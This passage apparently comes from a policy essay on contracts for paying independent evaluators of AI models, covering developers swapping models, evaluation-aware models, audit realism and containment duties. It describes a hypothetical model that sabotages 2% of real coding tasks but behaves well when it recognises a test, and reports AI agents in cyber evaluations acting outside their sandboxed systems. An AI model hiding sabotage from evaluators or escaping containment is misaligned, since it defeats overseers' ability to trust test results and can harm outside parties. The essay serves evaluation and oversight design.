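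An AI developer could do something similar by giving the evaluator a cautious version of its model and releasing a more permissive one. The fund therefore repeats some automated tests on the released product during the six months before it pays the holdback. It uses ordinary customer accounts, so the developer can't recognise the tests by who runs them, and keeps the dates secret. If the results have changed, the developer has to explain why. The evaluator still receives the holdback, because it reported accurately on the version it was given.

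A developer could also provide access so late that the evaluator has no time for the hard tests. Under this contract, the ten weeks begin only when the evaluator has everything listed in the plan, and the developer pays for any time the evaluator's staff spend waiting. If the developer never provides access, the published answer is "insufficient evidence".

### Models that suspect a test

The model may behave differently during an evaluation. GPT-5.5 often suspected that it was being tested. Such suspicion does not necessarily change a model's behaviour, but an evaluator cannot easily rule that out, and doing so may be getting harder. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes pre-release tests which indicate that several properties that help monitors catch an AI system's misbehaviour are weakening.

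Paying for accuracy does not help, because the back-check may have the same flaw as the original evaluation. Suppose a model sabotages 2% of real coding tasks but never does so when it recognises a test. The evaluator reports 0%, the second team also finds 0%, and the evaluator earns its full bonus. Both teams have correctly measured how the model behaves in tests, but the buyer wanted to know how it behaves in real use.

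Planted faults help only if they respond to tests the way real faults would. An evaluator can catch a model trained to sabotage whenever it can and still be deceived by a more cautious one. Treutlein and colleagues say researchers still need to try harder cases, including saboteurs that can recognise an evaluation.

More realistic tests are a partial answer. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, measured how hard it was to distinguish real use from conversations run by an automated auditor looking for models that cheat on coding tasks. Giving the auditor real instructions, tool descriptions and code raised its average realism score from 4.6% to 32.8%. The models cheated about as often as before, so recognising the less realistic tests had probably not affected this behaviour much. The result might differ for a model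 with more to hide.

The contract therefore requires the developer to supply such materials and pays the evaluator for using them as part of the hard tests. The report must also state how often the model showed signs of suspecting it was being tested. The fund should not cut the evaluator's pay when that rate is high, because the evaluator could lower the reported rate by looking less carefully.

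### Containment as an unpaid duty

An evaluation of dangerous abilities can itself cause harm. In August 2026, OpenAI (2026) reported that cyber tests by two outside evaluators, AISI and the security company Irregular, had gone beyond their intended limits. AISI had given the AI agents internet access to make the test realistic, but had not told them explicitly how they could use it. Irregular had meant to keep its tests offline, but a configuration error connected them to the internet. In both cases, models took actions outside the simulated systems they were supposed to attack.

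AISI noticed the activity three days after the evaluation began and contained it within about an hour. It then paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. By October it had resumed most of its testing, after tightening internet controls, adding real-time monitoring and reassessing how it designs tests, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

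AISI's staff earn salaries, so payment per finding did not cause the failure there. But most ways of paying evaluators would make such failures more likely, because containment takes time and money, adds nothing to the findings and can make a test less realistic. If a test escapes containment, strangers may bear most of the harm. An evaluator paid only for accurate results therefore has little financial reason to spend an extra week on isolation.

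For this reason, the contract pays $100,000 for a secure environment before any testing begins. An independent engineer must confirm that the environment isolates the tests, protects passwords and other credentials, and monitors the agents. The plan specifies which systems the agents may reach and when the evaluator must stop a test. OpenAI has said it will review similar terms for its own outside evaluations.

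The payment terms must also make it easy for the evaluator to stop a test. If the evaluator halts a hard test because of a possible escape, the fund pays for the lost days and extends the deadline. Otherwise, halting the test could cost the evaluator $45,000.

The contract requires the evaluator to notify the fund, the developer and anyone affected within 24 hours of discovering a possible escape. The evaluator keeps its holdback if it does so and loses all of it if it conceals an escape. The contract pays no bonus for finishing without an incident, because an evaluator could earn one by failing to look for incidents or by hiding them.
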